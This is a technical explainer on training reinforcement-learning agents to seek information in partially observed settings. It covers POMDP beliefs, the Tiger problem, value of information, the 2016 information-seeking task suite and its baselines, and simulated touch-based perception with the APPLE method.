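# Training reinforcement-learning agents to gather information in partially observed environments

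## How an agent acts when part of the world is hidden

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far, and training aims to find a policy that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

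A chess program sees the whole board before it moves, but most agents outside board games see only part of their environment. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in a north-east corner but cannot tell whether it is on the fourth or seventh floor. Its best action may be to go and read a sign on the wall. Reading the sign takes time and earns no reward, so it helps only by improving the robot's later choices. An agent in this position has to work out which facts it needs, which look, touch or question would supply them, and when to stop and return to the task. Usually it also has an information budget, a limit on how many observations, questions or steps it may use.

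### States, observations and beliefs

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of:

- a set of states s, each a full description of whatever matters in the environment
- a set of actions a
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a)
- a set of observations o
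- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o once action a has led to s′
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so that later rewards count for less.

The agent receives observations but never the state. The hidden state consists of the facts that matter for the task but that the agent does not see. The model does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot can learn that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

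In place of the state, the agent can keep a belief, written b(s): the probability it assigns to each possible state, given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front corrects that prediction by how well each state explains the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction. This omission produces wrong beliefs whenever the hidden state can change.

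A correct belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the next choice, so two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. Language-model agents, which act on a written log of past events, have trouble with this. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that the same model can act differently on two logs with the same implications. They propose a separate program that computes the belief and shows the language model only that. The program needs the transition and observation probabilities in advance, which an agent trained by RL usually lacks. Such an agent typically has a neural network with memory, and anything resembling a belief has to form inside the network during training.

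### The Tiger problem

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their program on two tasks, one of which is a puzzle that Kaelbling and colleagues had used in 1998. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely at the start. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It may also listen, which carries a penalty of 1, and it then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85.

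When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged, and the correction step raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still a loss. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and the value of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. If the second growl came from the right instead, the belief would return to one half. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

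| Lead of growls on one side | Belief that the tiger is there | Entropy of the belief (bits) | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.61 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.20 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.05 | +9.4 |

The last column does not subtract the penalties for listening. How long the agent should listen depends on what happens after it opens a door. Kaelbling and colleagues restart the game after every opened door, and the best policy is then to listen until one side has two more growls than the other. If the growl is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five. If the episode instead ends with the first door, extra listening no longer delays the next reward. At the original accuracy, waiting for a lead of three then averages about 5.2 after listening penalties, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two.

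Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, ran this one-door version for 5,000 episodes. A planner that looked six steps ahead chose correctly 99.5% of the time and averaged +5.15. A planner that looked one step ahead chose correctly 84.6% of the time, about the accuracy possible from a single growl, and averaged −7.98.

### What an observation is worth

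The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do by observing first than by acting at once. For the first growl it is −6.5 − (−45) = 38.5, which exceeds the penalty of 1 for listening, so the agent should listen. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) trace the idea to Howard's 1966 information value theory and define it for a whole course of action as the expected reward of the best policy that responds to observations minus that of the best plan that ignores them. Before any penalty for observing is subtracted, this difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore its observations.

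Uncertainty has a measure of its own, the entropy of the belief:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

It is 1 bit when two states are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. The information gain of an observing action is the expected fall in entropy:

I(a, b) = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) H(bₒ)

Here bₒ is the belief after observation o. The first growl in the Tiger problem has an information gain of 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and measure information in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

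Information gain can be a misleading stand-in for value, as the second growl shows. It provides another 0.21 bits on average, but it is worth nothing if the agent must open a door immediately afterwards, because neither outcome gives the agent a reason to switch doors. With probability 0.745 the second growl agrees with the first and opening is worth 6.7; with probability 0.255 it disagrees and opening is worth −45. The average is −6.5, the same as before the second growl. The second growl becomes valuable only when the agent may listen a third time if the first two conflict. The one-step planner fails because, after one growl, it calculates that listening again would lose 1 unit of reward and bring no benefit.

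An observation has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. A sensor that revealed which of eight equally likely colours the prize was painted would supply 3 bits of information but would not help an agent choose a door. Laouar and colleagues similarly object to planners that favour whatever reduces entropy, arguing that entropy alone does not capture the value of information. They also object to planners that merge similar beliefs, pointing out that observations can lead to very different beliefs that all support the same policy.

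Cooper and Velasquez found that an agent that valued only information gain opened the correct one of two doors 50.1% of the time, because its objective gave it no reason to prefer either door. A milder version of the problem appeared in a diagnosis task with four possible conditions and noisy tests, each of which reduced the reward by 1. With a very large bonus for information gain, the agent ran 13.2 tests per case and was right 99.3% of the time, for an average reward of −3.63. With a bonus one hundredth as large, it was right 97.1% of the time and its average reward was −1.50. These agents planned with a complete model of the task from the start, so the results don't show whether such bonuses help an agent that is still learning.

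### Remembering, choosing and using

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to replace a control board in an unfamiliar appliance. The connectors are mechanically identical, so the robot must move its camera to see which cable goes where before it unplugs anything. Hundreds of steps later, it has to recall that view and put each cable in the right socket. The repair could fail because the robot never looked, because it forgot what it saw, or because it remembered correctly but acted badly. Many benchmarks report little besides a success rate, which does not show which of these failures occurred.

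In *ActiveArena*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures to see, remember and act. In their 35 simulated tasks, a two-armed robot must turn its head and torso, or open containers, before it can know what to do. The robot's policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by RL. In scenes with new backgrounds and clutter, the best system succeeded 47.6% of the time. In 3.2% of its failures, it had never seen all the relevant objects. In another 7.3%, it had seen them all but did not have them all in its final view, and in the remaining 89.5%, they were all in view. With the camera fixed, success fell to 0.17%, and in 97.3% of failures the robot had never seen all the relevant objects. These categories are rough, because the final view is only a proxy for what the robot remembers, and the failures with every object in view combine bad decisions with poorly executed movements.

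*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates choosing where to look from remembering and combining what was seen. The researchers hid images of handwritten digits and let multimodal language models, none of them trained for the task, move a small window across them. With two digits side by side, Claude-5-Opus named both correctly in 91% of images when it saw the whole picture, but in only 13% when it saw one window at a time and could keep only written notes. When a program pasted the same glimpses into one picture, the model's score rose to 67%. So 54 of the 78 lost points were due to difficulty remembering and combining the glimpses, and had little to do with where the model looked. The remaining 24 points reflect the parts it never uncovered, along with any trouble it had reading an incomplete picture. Across models, even episodes that uncovered more than three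 quarters of both digits ended in a correct answer only 26% of the time.

Memory tests can also mislead because agents can pass them without long-term memory. In a pilot by Strauss and colleagues, agents had to recall a cue from the start of a grid-world maze while keeping only the last three or five inputs. Some used the cue to decide whether to keep turning right and back again every two steps, then worked out the answer from their recent movements when they had to choose.

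### Exploring in training and searching within an episode

RL researchers also use the word "exploration" for trying actions during training whose consequences the agent does not yet know, such as opening doors until it learns that finding the tiger brings a large penalty. This exploration takes place across episodes and can stop when training stops. But even a perfectly trained agent must listen for the tiger in every episode, because the tiger's position is set anew each time. Cooper and Velasquez distinguish between not knowing how the world works and not knowing which state a familiar world is in. In a game that the agent has never played, the rules are also hidden, and the two kinds of exploration merge.

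The first kind of exploration can fail to discover the second. An untrained agent does not yet connect growls with doors, so listening lowers its reward by 1 and changes nothing. Trial and error therefore initially teaches it not to listen. Listening increases reward only once the agent responds to what it hears, but the agent must keep listening to learn how to respond. Long episodes add the difficulty of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Strauss and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents built on transformers, the neural networks behind language models, failed at long tasks when they first had to act in order to see a cue. They propose crediting an observation with the improvement it makes to later decisions, but this is still untested.

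### A floor and a ceiling

An agent's raw score is a poor measure of how well it searches unless it is compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a random searcher, which chooses its observations at random. The ceiling is the score of a known-state agent, which is given the hidden state and never needs to search. A score of 70% may be poor if the floor is 65%, or excellent if the ceiling is 72%. The whole-image score in Toh and colleagues' experiment is a ceiling of this kind. It has to be measured separately for each agent, because on two-digit images it ranged from 62% to 97% across the models.

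With both in hand, one can calculate the share of the gap closed:

(trained searcher − random searcher) / (known-state agent − random searcher)

All three scores must come from the same measure on the same task. A value of zero means that the trained agent searches no better than chance, and a value of one means that it does as well as if nothing had been hidden. This value is meant for comparing benchmarks and is not a standard metric of the field. A value of one is not always attainable. In the Tiger problem, an agent that knows the state earns 10 every time, while the best possible agent that has to listen averages about 5.2, because listening reduces the reward and the growls sometimes point to the wrong door.

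The known-state agent is also a poor model to copy, because it walks straight to the safe door and never shows that listening might be useful. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes this point about planners that solve a hidden-state problem through its known-state version, and finds them unsuitable for the Tiger problem. Methods that use the hidden state to train robots have to overcome the same difficulty.

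The choice of random searcher for the floor also matters, because some have been trained to interpret what they find and others have not. Suppose a searcher tosses a coin to decide whether to listen once before it opens a door. If it ignores the growl when it picks a door, it averages −45.5. If it has learned to open the door opposite the growl, it averages about −26, although its choice of observations is just as random. An agent that always listens once and acts on what it hears averages −7.5, which closes 68% of the gap measured from the untrained floor and 52% measured from the trained one. Only the trained floor isolates the choice of what to observe, because measuring from the untrained one also gives the agent credit for learning what a growl means.

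## The 2016 suite of information-seeking tasks

*Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) introduced four tasks in which an agent has to ask for small pieces of a hidden picture or phrase. The tasks were modeled on the game 20 Questions, where a good question rules out many of the remaining possibilities and the best next question depends on the answers so far. For two of the tasks, the paper reported scores for a random searcher and for a network that saw everything, so readers can calculate how much of the gap between them an agent closed.

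Researchers had trained information-seeking agents by RL before Bachman and colleagues did so in 2016. In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) credit Dulac-Arnold and colleagues with using RL in 2011 to choose which features of a data item to reveal before classifying it. Researchers now call this problem active feature acquisition. Bachman and colleagues put picture and word tasks into one framework, with a tight limit on how much information the agent could gather, and added a reward for learning about the environment. Their closest forerunners were two systems that read images a piece at a time.

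### RAM and DRAW

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) introduced the recurrent attention model (RAM) in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*. At each step RAM receives a glimpse made of several square patches centred on one point. Each patch is twice as wide as the one before, and all are scaled to the same size, so the centre is sharp and the surroundings are blurred. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, combines the glimpses, picks the next point and finally names the object in the image. Picking a point involves a random draw, which the gradient used in ordinary training cannot pass through, so they trained that part by RL, with a reward of 1 for a correct final label and 0 otherwise. They trained the part that names the object by ordinary supervised learning, since the correct labels were known.

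The same method worked when the agent also had to act. On a 24-by-24 screen, an agent with a small movable window had to catch a falling ball with a paddle. It received reward only for catches, yet it learned to follow the ball and caught it about 85% of the time.

*DRAW* (Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues, 2015) does not use RL. DRAW is mainly a system for generating images, but its reading mechanism can also be used to classify them. It reads an image through a 12-by-12 grid of blurred filters. The network controls the grid's position and spacing, so it can cover the whole image coarsely or zoom in on a small part. Shifting the grid slightly changes the reading only slightly, so backpropagation, which traces a network's error back to its parameters, can determine which way the grid should move.

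Both systems could therefore get a blurred view of the whole image before looking closely. In the hardest test of RAM, the widest patch was 96 pixels across and the image was 100. Bachman and colleagues' agents normally had no such view.

### The recipe

Each item in the suite has two parts, x and y. The agent may ask questions about x, for example a photograph. It may not ask about y, the fact it has to predict, such as whether the person in the photograph is wearing a hat. All questions come from a fixed list of fewer than 1,000. In the picture tasks, a question names a block of 4 by 4 pixels and the answer is the content of that block. The agent may ask T questions, and after every answer it makes a new prediction and receives a reward for how good the prediction is. Training looks for network parameters θ that maximise

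E[ Σₜ Rₜ( f(q₁, a₁, …, qₜ, aₜ), x, y ) ]

Here qₜ is question t, aₜ is its answer, f is the agent's prediction from everything it has learned so far, and Rₜ is the reward for that prediction. The average E is over the items in the dataset and the questions the agent's policy chooses. In the hat example, Rₜ could be the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the right answer, which is 0 if that probability is 1 and −1 if it is 1/2.

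Because the rewards add up over all steps, an agent can score higher by becoming fairly confident early than by becoming certain late. Suppose one line of questioning immediately raises the probability of the right answer to 0.71 and keeps it there for three steps. Its rewards are about −0.5 each, or −1.5 in total. Another line leaves the agent at even odds for two steps and makes it certain at the third, for a total of −2. The first earns the higher total, although the second ends with the better prediction, and the reported accuracies measure the final prediction.

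The agent is a single neural network. It receives the picture with unseen pixels blanked out, plus a map of which pixels are visible. It predicts y, reconstructs the whole of x, assigns a probability to each question it has not yet asked, and estimates the reward still to come. Bachman and colleagues assumed that answers never change and that the agent has a perfect record of them. Repeating a question would therefore be useless, so they removed each question from the list once the agent had asked it. This design also rules out the memory failures that Toh and colleagues measured in language models.

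### The two-part gradient

The objective depends on θ in two ways, because the same network chooses the questions and predicts from the answers. The simplest case is a single question. If the policy asks question q with probability π(q) and the resulting prediction earns R(q), the expected reward is Σ π(q) R(q), summed over all questions. The product rule gives its gradient:

Σ R(q) ∇π(q) + Σ π(q) ∇R(q)

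Since ∇π(q) equals π(q) ∇log π(q), both sums are averages over the questions that the agent actually asks, and the trainer can estimate them by running the agent. For T questions, the two parts become

E[ Σₜ ∇log π(qₜ | hₜ) × (Gₜ − V(hₜ)) ] and E[ Σₜ ∇Rₜ ]

where hₜ is the record of questions and answers before question t, Gₜ is the total reward from that question onward, and V(hₜ) is the network's estimate of that total. The part on the left improves the choice of questions. A question becomes more likely if more reward followed it than the network expected, and less likely if less did. Subtracting V leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy. The part on the right improves the predictions, given whatever questions the agent happens to ask. It needs no trial and error, because the trainer knows the right answer and can calculate how the reward would change with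 the prediction.

RAM's training was already split this way, and later work on touch uses the same gradient. To train the part that chooses questions, Bachman and colleagues used generalized advantage estimation, which combines several estimates of how much better a question turned out than expected.

This arrangement avoids the failure described earlier for the Tiger problem, where an untrained agent learns not to listen because it cannot yet use what it hears. Questions in the picture tasks carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to stop asking. It learns to predict from the answers even when its questions are close to random, and better questions then begin to earn more reward. However, the predictor specialises in the answers that the current policy tends to get, so it may do poorly on answers to questions the policy seldom asks. This matters for the random baselines below.

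### Rewarding knowledge of the whole picture

The reward in the general recipe has an extrinsic part, for doing the task, and an intrinsic part, for learning about x. Let L(t) be the log-probability that the agent's reconstruction gives to the true x just before question t. The intrinsic reward for question t is L(t + 1) − L(t), the improvement that its answer brought. Over T questions these improvements add up to

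[L(2) − L(1)] + [L(3) − L(2)] + … + [L(T + 1) − L(T)] = L(T + 1) − L(1)

Every term in the middle cancels. L(1) is the accuracy before the first question, which no choice of questions can affect, so the total depends only on how well the agent knows x at the end. The agent cannot increase its total reward by spreading the same knowledge over many small steps, or by misleading itself and then recovering. But it receives the reward as soon as an answer helps, which eases credit assignment. The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount, an early gain counts more than a late one, and the agent has less reason to ask a question that helps only through later questions.

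If the agent's beliefs are correct, the expected intrinsic reward equals the information gain defined earlier. In the Tiger problem, the first growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time, which raises the log-probability of the tiger's true location by 0.77 bits, from −1 to −0.23. A growl from the wrong side lowers it by 1.74 bits. The average is 0.85 × 0.77 − 0.15 × 1.74, or 0.39 bits, which equals the information gain of the first growl.

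The intrinsic reward therefore has the same weakness as information gain. It rewards the agent for information about anything in x, including parts that are irrelevant to y. If the question is whether someone is wearing a hat, the agent can earn as much intrinsic reward for seeing a patterned curtain behind the person as for seeing the brim of the hat. Later systems limit the reward to task-relevant information.

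The intrinsic reward also requires the trainer to have all of x, because the trainer must compare the reconstruction with the truth after every question. This requirement is easy to meet with a collection of photographs, but for a robot in an unfamiliar building, it is possible that nobody has all of x.

### Searching for a digit among clutter

Mnih and colleagues devised the first of the four tasks, cluttered MNIST, to test RAM. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. In Bachman and colleagues' version, a digit in a 28-by-28-pixel square is placed at random on a 104-by-104-pixel canvas with eight 8-by-8-pixel fragments of other digits. The agent has to name the complete digit. It can look at 41 blocks, or 656 pixels, which is 6% of the canvas and less than the 784 pixels in the digit's square. Bachman and colleagues switched off the intrinsic reward for this task.

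The trained agent misidentified 4.5% of the digits. In some of these cases, it ran out of questions before finding the digit because the clutter had misled it.

Finding the digit with such small peeks is hard because an empty block rules out the positions around it but doesn't show which direction to look in next. The canvas contains 676 blocks, and an agent that picked them at random would need roughly a dozen peeks on average to touch the digit's square. Even finding a pen stroke doesn't confirm that the agent has found the digit, since the clutter is made of pen strokes too.

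The researchers then gave the agent a coarse overview, the whole canvas shrunk to 13 by 13 values. The error fell to 2.5% after only 10 peeks and to 1.5% after 20, and the agent went to the digit with little or no searching. At this scale the digit is three to four cells wide and a piece of clutter is about one cell wide, so the overview almost shows where the digit is. The original agent's main difficulty was evidently locating the digit rather than reading it. Learning to search did not make up for the lack of an overview, even with four times as many peeks.

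Bachman and colleagues write that their model classifies better than both RAM and DRAW on a much smaller information budget, but the claim holds against DRAW only for the version with the overview.

| System | Values read from the image | Error |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, 8 glimpses | 4,608 | 8.11% |
| DRAW, 4 glimpses | 576 | 4.18% |
| DRAW, 8 glimpses | 1,152 | 3.36% |
| 2016 agent, 41 peeks | 656 | 4.5% |
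| 2016 agent, overview and 10 peeks | 329 | 2.5% |
| 2016 agent, overview and 20 peeks | 489 | 1.5% |

Without the overview, the agent read more values than DRAW did in four glimpses and made slightly more errors. The RAM figure comes from Gregor and colleagues; Mnih and colleagues report a higher error of 10.83% in their own table. Bachman and colleagues acknowledge that neither DRAW nor RAM was built to limit how much information it used, which biases the comparison in favour of their own agent.

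Counting values is a crude measure of information, because a value in a peek is one pixel, while a value in the overview summarises 64 and a value in a wide DRAW glimpse also blends many. Researchers who cared only about accuracy soon did better with larger glimpses. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) reports an error of 0.6% with six glimpses of 26 by 26 pixels, or more than 4,000 values in total.

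### Checking statements about coloured shapes

BlockWorld is a set of artificial images that Bachman and colleagues made for their second task. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains three objects that don't overlap. Each object is a triangle, square, cross or diamond in one of four colours, and no two objects in an image share both shape and colour. The agent receives a statement, such as "the blue triangle is above the yellow diamond", and has to decide whether it is true. The researchers made false statements from true ones by changing the relation or the shape or colour of one object. A statement can be false because the objects are in the wrong positions or because one of them isn't in the image.

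The right place to look therefore depends on the statement and on what the agent has already found. In the paper's example run, the agent explored until its fifth question, when it found a triangle near the top and its confidence in the statement rose. At its eighth question, it found a yellow cross where the statement required a yellow diamond, and its confidence fell. It used its remaining questions to trace the outlines of the objects.

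With 20 questions, which reveal 8% of the image, the agent was right 96% of the time. It scored 71% with randomly chosen questions, and a similar network that saw the whole image scored 98.2%. Choosing its own questions closed 92% of the gap between those two scores, or (96 − 71) / (98.2 − 71). Bachman and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the agent exploring without ever finding the object it needed.

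### Questions about faces

The third task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Bachman and colleagues chose ten that they thought a viewer could judge from one region of the face, such as eyeglasses, earrings or an open mouth. They told the agent which one to determine. The images again measured 64 by 64 pixels.

| Task | Questions | Random questions | Trained agent | Whole image | Share of the gap closed |
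|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockWorld | 20 | 71% | 96% | 98.2% | 92% |
| CelebA | 2 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 88.3% | 56% |
| CelebA | 5 | 76.5% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 80% |
| CelebA | 20 | 76.5% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 90% |

The agent closed more than half of the gap after two questions, having seen less than 1% of the picture. Faces in cropped portraits are always in about the same place, so the agent can learn in training where the mouth or the ears will be and has little to search for. In BlockWorld, the objects' positions vary from image to image.

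The random searcher's score on CelebA looks suspicious. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) lists how common each attribute is in the collection. Only 2.3% of the faces are labelled "bald", for instance, so always answering "no" to that question is right 97.7% of the time. If all ten attributes come up equally often, always giving the more common answer, without looking at the pictures, is right 76.5% of the time. The random searcher scored exactly this, which implies that its peeks did not help.

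Twenty random blocks would show 8% of the picture, scattered over the whole face, and would very likely help a trained predictor at least sometimes to tell whether someone is male. The predictor had probably learned from the trained policy's questions and couldn't use the answers to random ones. Bachman and colleagues say that they ran their model with a random policy, but not whether they retrained its predictor for that policy. If they didn't, the share of the gap closed includes the benefit of learning to interpret the answers, as with the untrained floor in the Tiger example. For example, if a retrained random searcher had scored 82%, the trained agent's 87.1% would close 81% of the gap, not 90%. The BlockWorld figure may have the same problem.

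Label errors also affect the ceiling, since even a perfect observer would lose points on them. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) compared the labels with careful new annotations and found that 43% of the "bald" labels were wrong. For earrings, 17% of the positive labels and 8% of the negative ones disagreed with the new annotations. Given how common earrings are in the collection, about one earring label in ten is wrong. Part of the disagreement may come from cropping, which can cut off an earring that was visible in the full photograph.

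Some of the agent's mistakes also had nothing to do with search. In one illustrated failure, it looked at the eyes but misjudged whether they were narrow. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard classifier on complete pictures, and it missed 68% of the faces labeled as having narrow eyes.

### Hangman

In the last task, the hidden x is a run of 16 characters from Text8, a corpus of Wikipedia text. The agent guesses one character at a time, and the environment reveals every position where it occurs. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the character is present and −1 if it is absent. The total reward for a completed game is therefore the number of different characters in the text minus the number of wrong guesses. One of the paper's examples is "that weight gain", which contains eight different letters and a space, so the maximum total reward is 9.

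Questions now carry their own rewards and penalties. Guessing a character that has a 50% chance of being present earns an average immediate reward of 0, compared with 0.8 for one that has a 90% chance. But the 50% guess resolves more uncertainty about which characters are present (1 bit compared with 0.47), so it can still be worthwhile early on if the answer prevents later misses.

Bachman and colleagues present the results only as a graph. Each curve shows the fraction of games a player has completed within a given number of wrong guesses. One curve is for guessing at random and another is for guessing letters by their frequency in the training text. Three more show the trained agent after 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 updates. Neither baseline uses the letters already on the board to choose the next one, so beating them would not show how well the agent uses its clues compared with, say,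 a program that looks up which words still fit.

In a popular account of the work, Microsoft describes an additional Battleship-like game called War Boat and says that the agents often perform "at super-human levels". The paper contains no human scores and no results for War Boat.

### Comparisons the suite lacks

The experiments don't establish Bachman and colleagues' claim that a general reward for gaining information can improve performance on a particular task. The intrinsic reward was off for cluttered MNIST, and the paper doesn't compare scores with and without it on any other task. Such a comparison would not be enough either, because the reward enters both parts of the gradient. It encourages the policy to ask informative questions, and it also trains the network to reconstruct the picture, which could improve its predictions even if its questions stayed the same. Separating these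 effects would require a third agent that learns to reconstruct the picture but whose policy receives no reward for doing so.

Later researchers ran tests closer to what is needed. *Active Feature Acquisition with Generative Surrogate Models* (2020) includes ablations, which remove one component at a time, for an agent that receives both intermediate rewards and extra information from a model of the data. *Emergence of Exploratory Look-Around Behaviors through Active Observation Completion* (2019) trained a policy only to fill in the unseen parts of a scene or object. It separately trained predictors for four other tasks on random glimpses, then let the policy choose their glimpses. Since each predictor had already learned to use random glimpses, any improvement must come from where the policy chose to look. Similarly, Schütz and colleagues compare methods of active feature acquisition by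 giving every method the same separately trained predictor.

It is also unclear whether the 2016 tasks require RL. The paper doesn't compare its RL agents with a one-step rule that always asks the question with the highest immediate information gain. Schütz and colleagues built a dataset, CUBE-NM, on which such a rule does badly. One "context" feature of each item determines which group of ten features is informative, but it carries no information about the label on its own, so asking for it first gives no immediate information gain. With five groups and no noise, the one-step rule needs an average of 8.9 features to determine the label, compared with 3.25 for the best policy. One of the RL methods they tested learned to ask for the context feature consistently, though not always first, while another never asked for it. Across the whole benchmark, one-step methods were often among the best,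 and many of the RL methods gave unstable results.

Planning ahead can nevertheless help on pictures. Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, trained a model to choose a classifier's questions without using RL. They worked backward from the last question and estimated the eventual error separately for each number of questions remaining. On small pictures of clothing with 20 candidate pixels, the method was 10.2 percentage points more accurate than its one-step version when both could see four pixels. The average advantage over five pixel budgets was 3.5 points.

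Bachman and colleagues wanted agents to ask not only "what's over there?" but also "what would happen if…?" None of their four tasks tests the second kind of question, because the agent can uncover the picture or phrase but not change it, and a question has the same answer whenever the agent asks it. The agent also never has to decide when it has enough information to stop, although Mnih and colleagues had already reported preliminary success in training RAM to make that decision.

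Yuan, Fu and colleagues, including Trischler, successfully applied the framework to reading comprehension in *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Information Seeking Agents*. They hid most of the text in the tests and let agents uncover it with commands. It is less clear whether a trained agent's search strategy would transfer beyond what it was trained on. Bachman and colleagues trained on each task separately and drew the test items from the same distribution as the training items. They report no trial in which the CelebA agent had to judge an eleventh attribute, or in which the BlockWorld agent was given a new shape or a fourth object.

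## Identifying objects by touch

A fingertip feels only the patch it presses on, so a robot that has to identify an object by touch alone must first find the object and then choose further touches that distinguish it from similar ones. Each touch takes time and may push the object out of place. *Tactile MNIST* (Schneider, Duret and colleagues, 2025) introduces a suite of simulated tasks of this kind, and *APPLE* (Schneider, de Farias and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, describes a method for learning them. The trained agents clearly outperform random touching on some tasks but do no better on several others.

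### The tasks

The agent controls a simulated GelSight Mini, a soft gel pad with a camera behind it that photographs the dent an object makes. In the TactileMNIST task, a solid model of a handwritten digit, up to 10 cm across, lies at a random position and angle on a 12 cm square plate. The agent has 16 touches and names the digit after each one. Unlike Bachman and colleagues' agents, which could inspect any block of a picture at any time, this agent can move its sensor at most 1.5 cm along each axis between touches, so a touch in the wrong place also delays the next useful one.

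The suite has seven other touch tasks:

- TactileMNISTVolume asks for the volume of a digit.
- Toolbox asks for the position and orientation of a 24 cm wrench on a 30 cm square plate, with 64 touches.
- Starstruck asks how many stars, from one to three, lie among circles and squares.
- PrimitiveGeometries asks whether an object is a cylinder, a cuboid, a triangular prism or half a cylinder. Their flat tops all feel the same, so the agent has to tilt the sensor over an edge.
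- The remaining three ask for the volume of such a shape, the volume of an industrial part, and the centre of mass of an industrial part.

In every task except Starstruck, the simulator shifts the object slightly at random to stand in for the push of a touch. It does not calculate the actual push in any task. Because the object may have moved since an earlier touch, touching the same place twice can be worthwhile, unlike repeating a question in the 2016 suite.

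The touch tasks extend Active Perception Gym (ap_gym), a set of 11 lighter tasks that need no simulated touch sensor. In four of these, the agent classifies an image through a small window, and in two it works out where in an image a given fragment belongs. The simplest is CircleSquare, in which a 28-by-28-pixel image contains either a circle or a square. The agent sees 5 by 5 pixels at a time and has 16 steps. The background gets steadily lighter or darker towards the shape, so the agent can follow the shading to find it.

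In the other five ap_gym tasks, the agent has to work out its own position, which changes whenever it moves. In LightDark, it receives position readings that are accurate only near a light. It has to head for the light without knowing its exact starting position, and update its estimate after every move. In the other four tasks, it receives the distances to the surrounding walls in eight directions. Two of these use the same map in every episode, so the agent can memorise it during training. In the other two, the agent receives a new map in each episode and has to match its readings to it.

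Moving targets also complicate the reward. LightDark subtracts the agent's prediction error from its reward at every step and ends the episode if the agent walks out of bounds. An agent could therefore increase its total reward by leaving as soon as possible. To remove this incentive, LightDark adds a constant reward of 1 per step.

### How APPLE trains an agent

APPLE stands for Active Perception Policy Learning. At each step of a touch task:

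1. The sensor touches the plate and returns an image and its own position.
2. A vision transformer, a neural network for images, turns the image into a list of numbers, to which the agent adds the position.
3. A second transformer reads the entries for all touches so far and produces a summary of the history.
4. From this summary, the agent predicts the answer yₜ and chooses its next movement aₜ.
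5. The training program compares the prediction with the true answer y*ₜ and calculates the reward:

r(hₜ, aₜ) − ℓ(y*ₜ, yₜ)

Here hₜ is the rest of the hidden state, and r is only a small penalty for large movements. The loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction is; for a digit, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the right answer. As in the 2016 suite, predictions count at every step, which rewards early confidence. But APPLE has no intrinsic reward, so the agent gets no reward for learning anything that does not improve its answer.

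The gradient has the same two parts as in the 2016 suite, one for choosing observations and one for interpreting them. APPLE differs mainly in how it estimates the first part. REINFORCE, the RL method that trained RAM, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used later method, are "on-policy", which means they learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard the data. APPLE's two versions are built on soft actor-critic (SAC) and CrossQ, which are "off-policy". They store past touches in a replay buffer and learn from them many times.

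Both versions train a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of making a movement after a given history. The policy learns to choose movements with high estimates. SAC keeps slowly changing copies of its Q-networks to stabilise training. CrossQ uses a form of normalisation instead, which cut training time by 53% on average.

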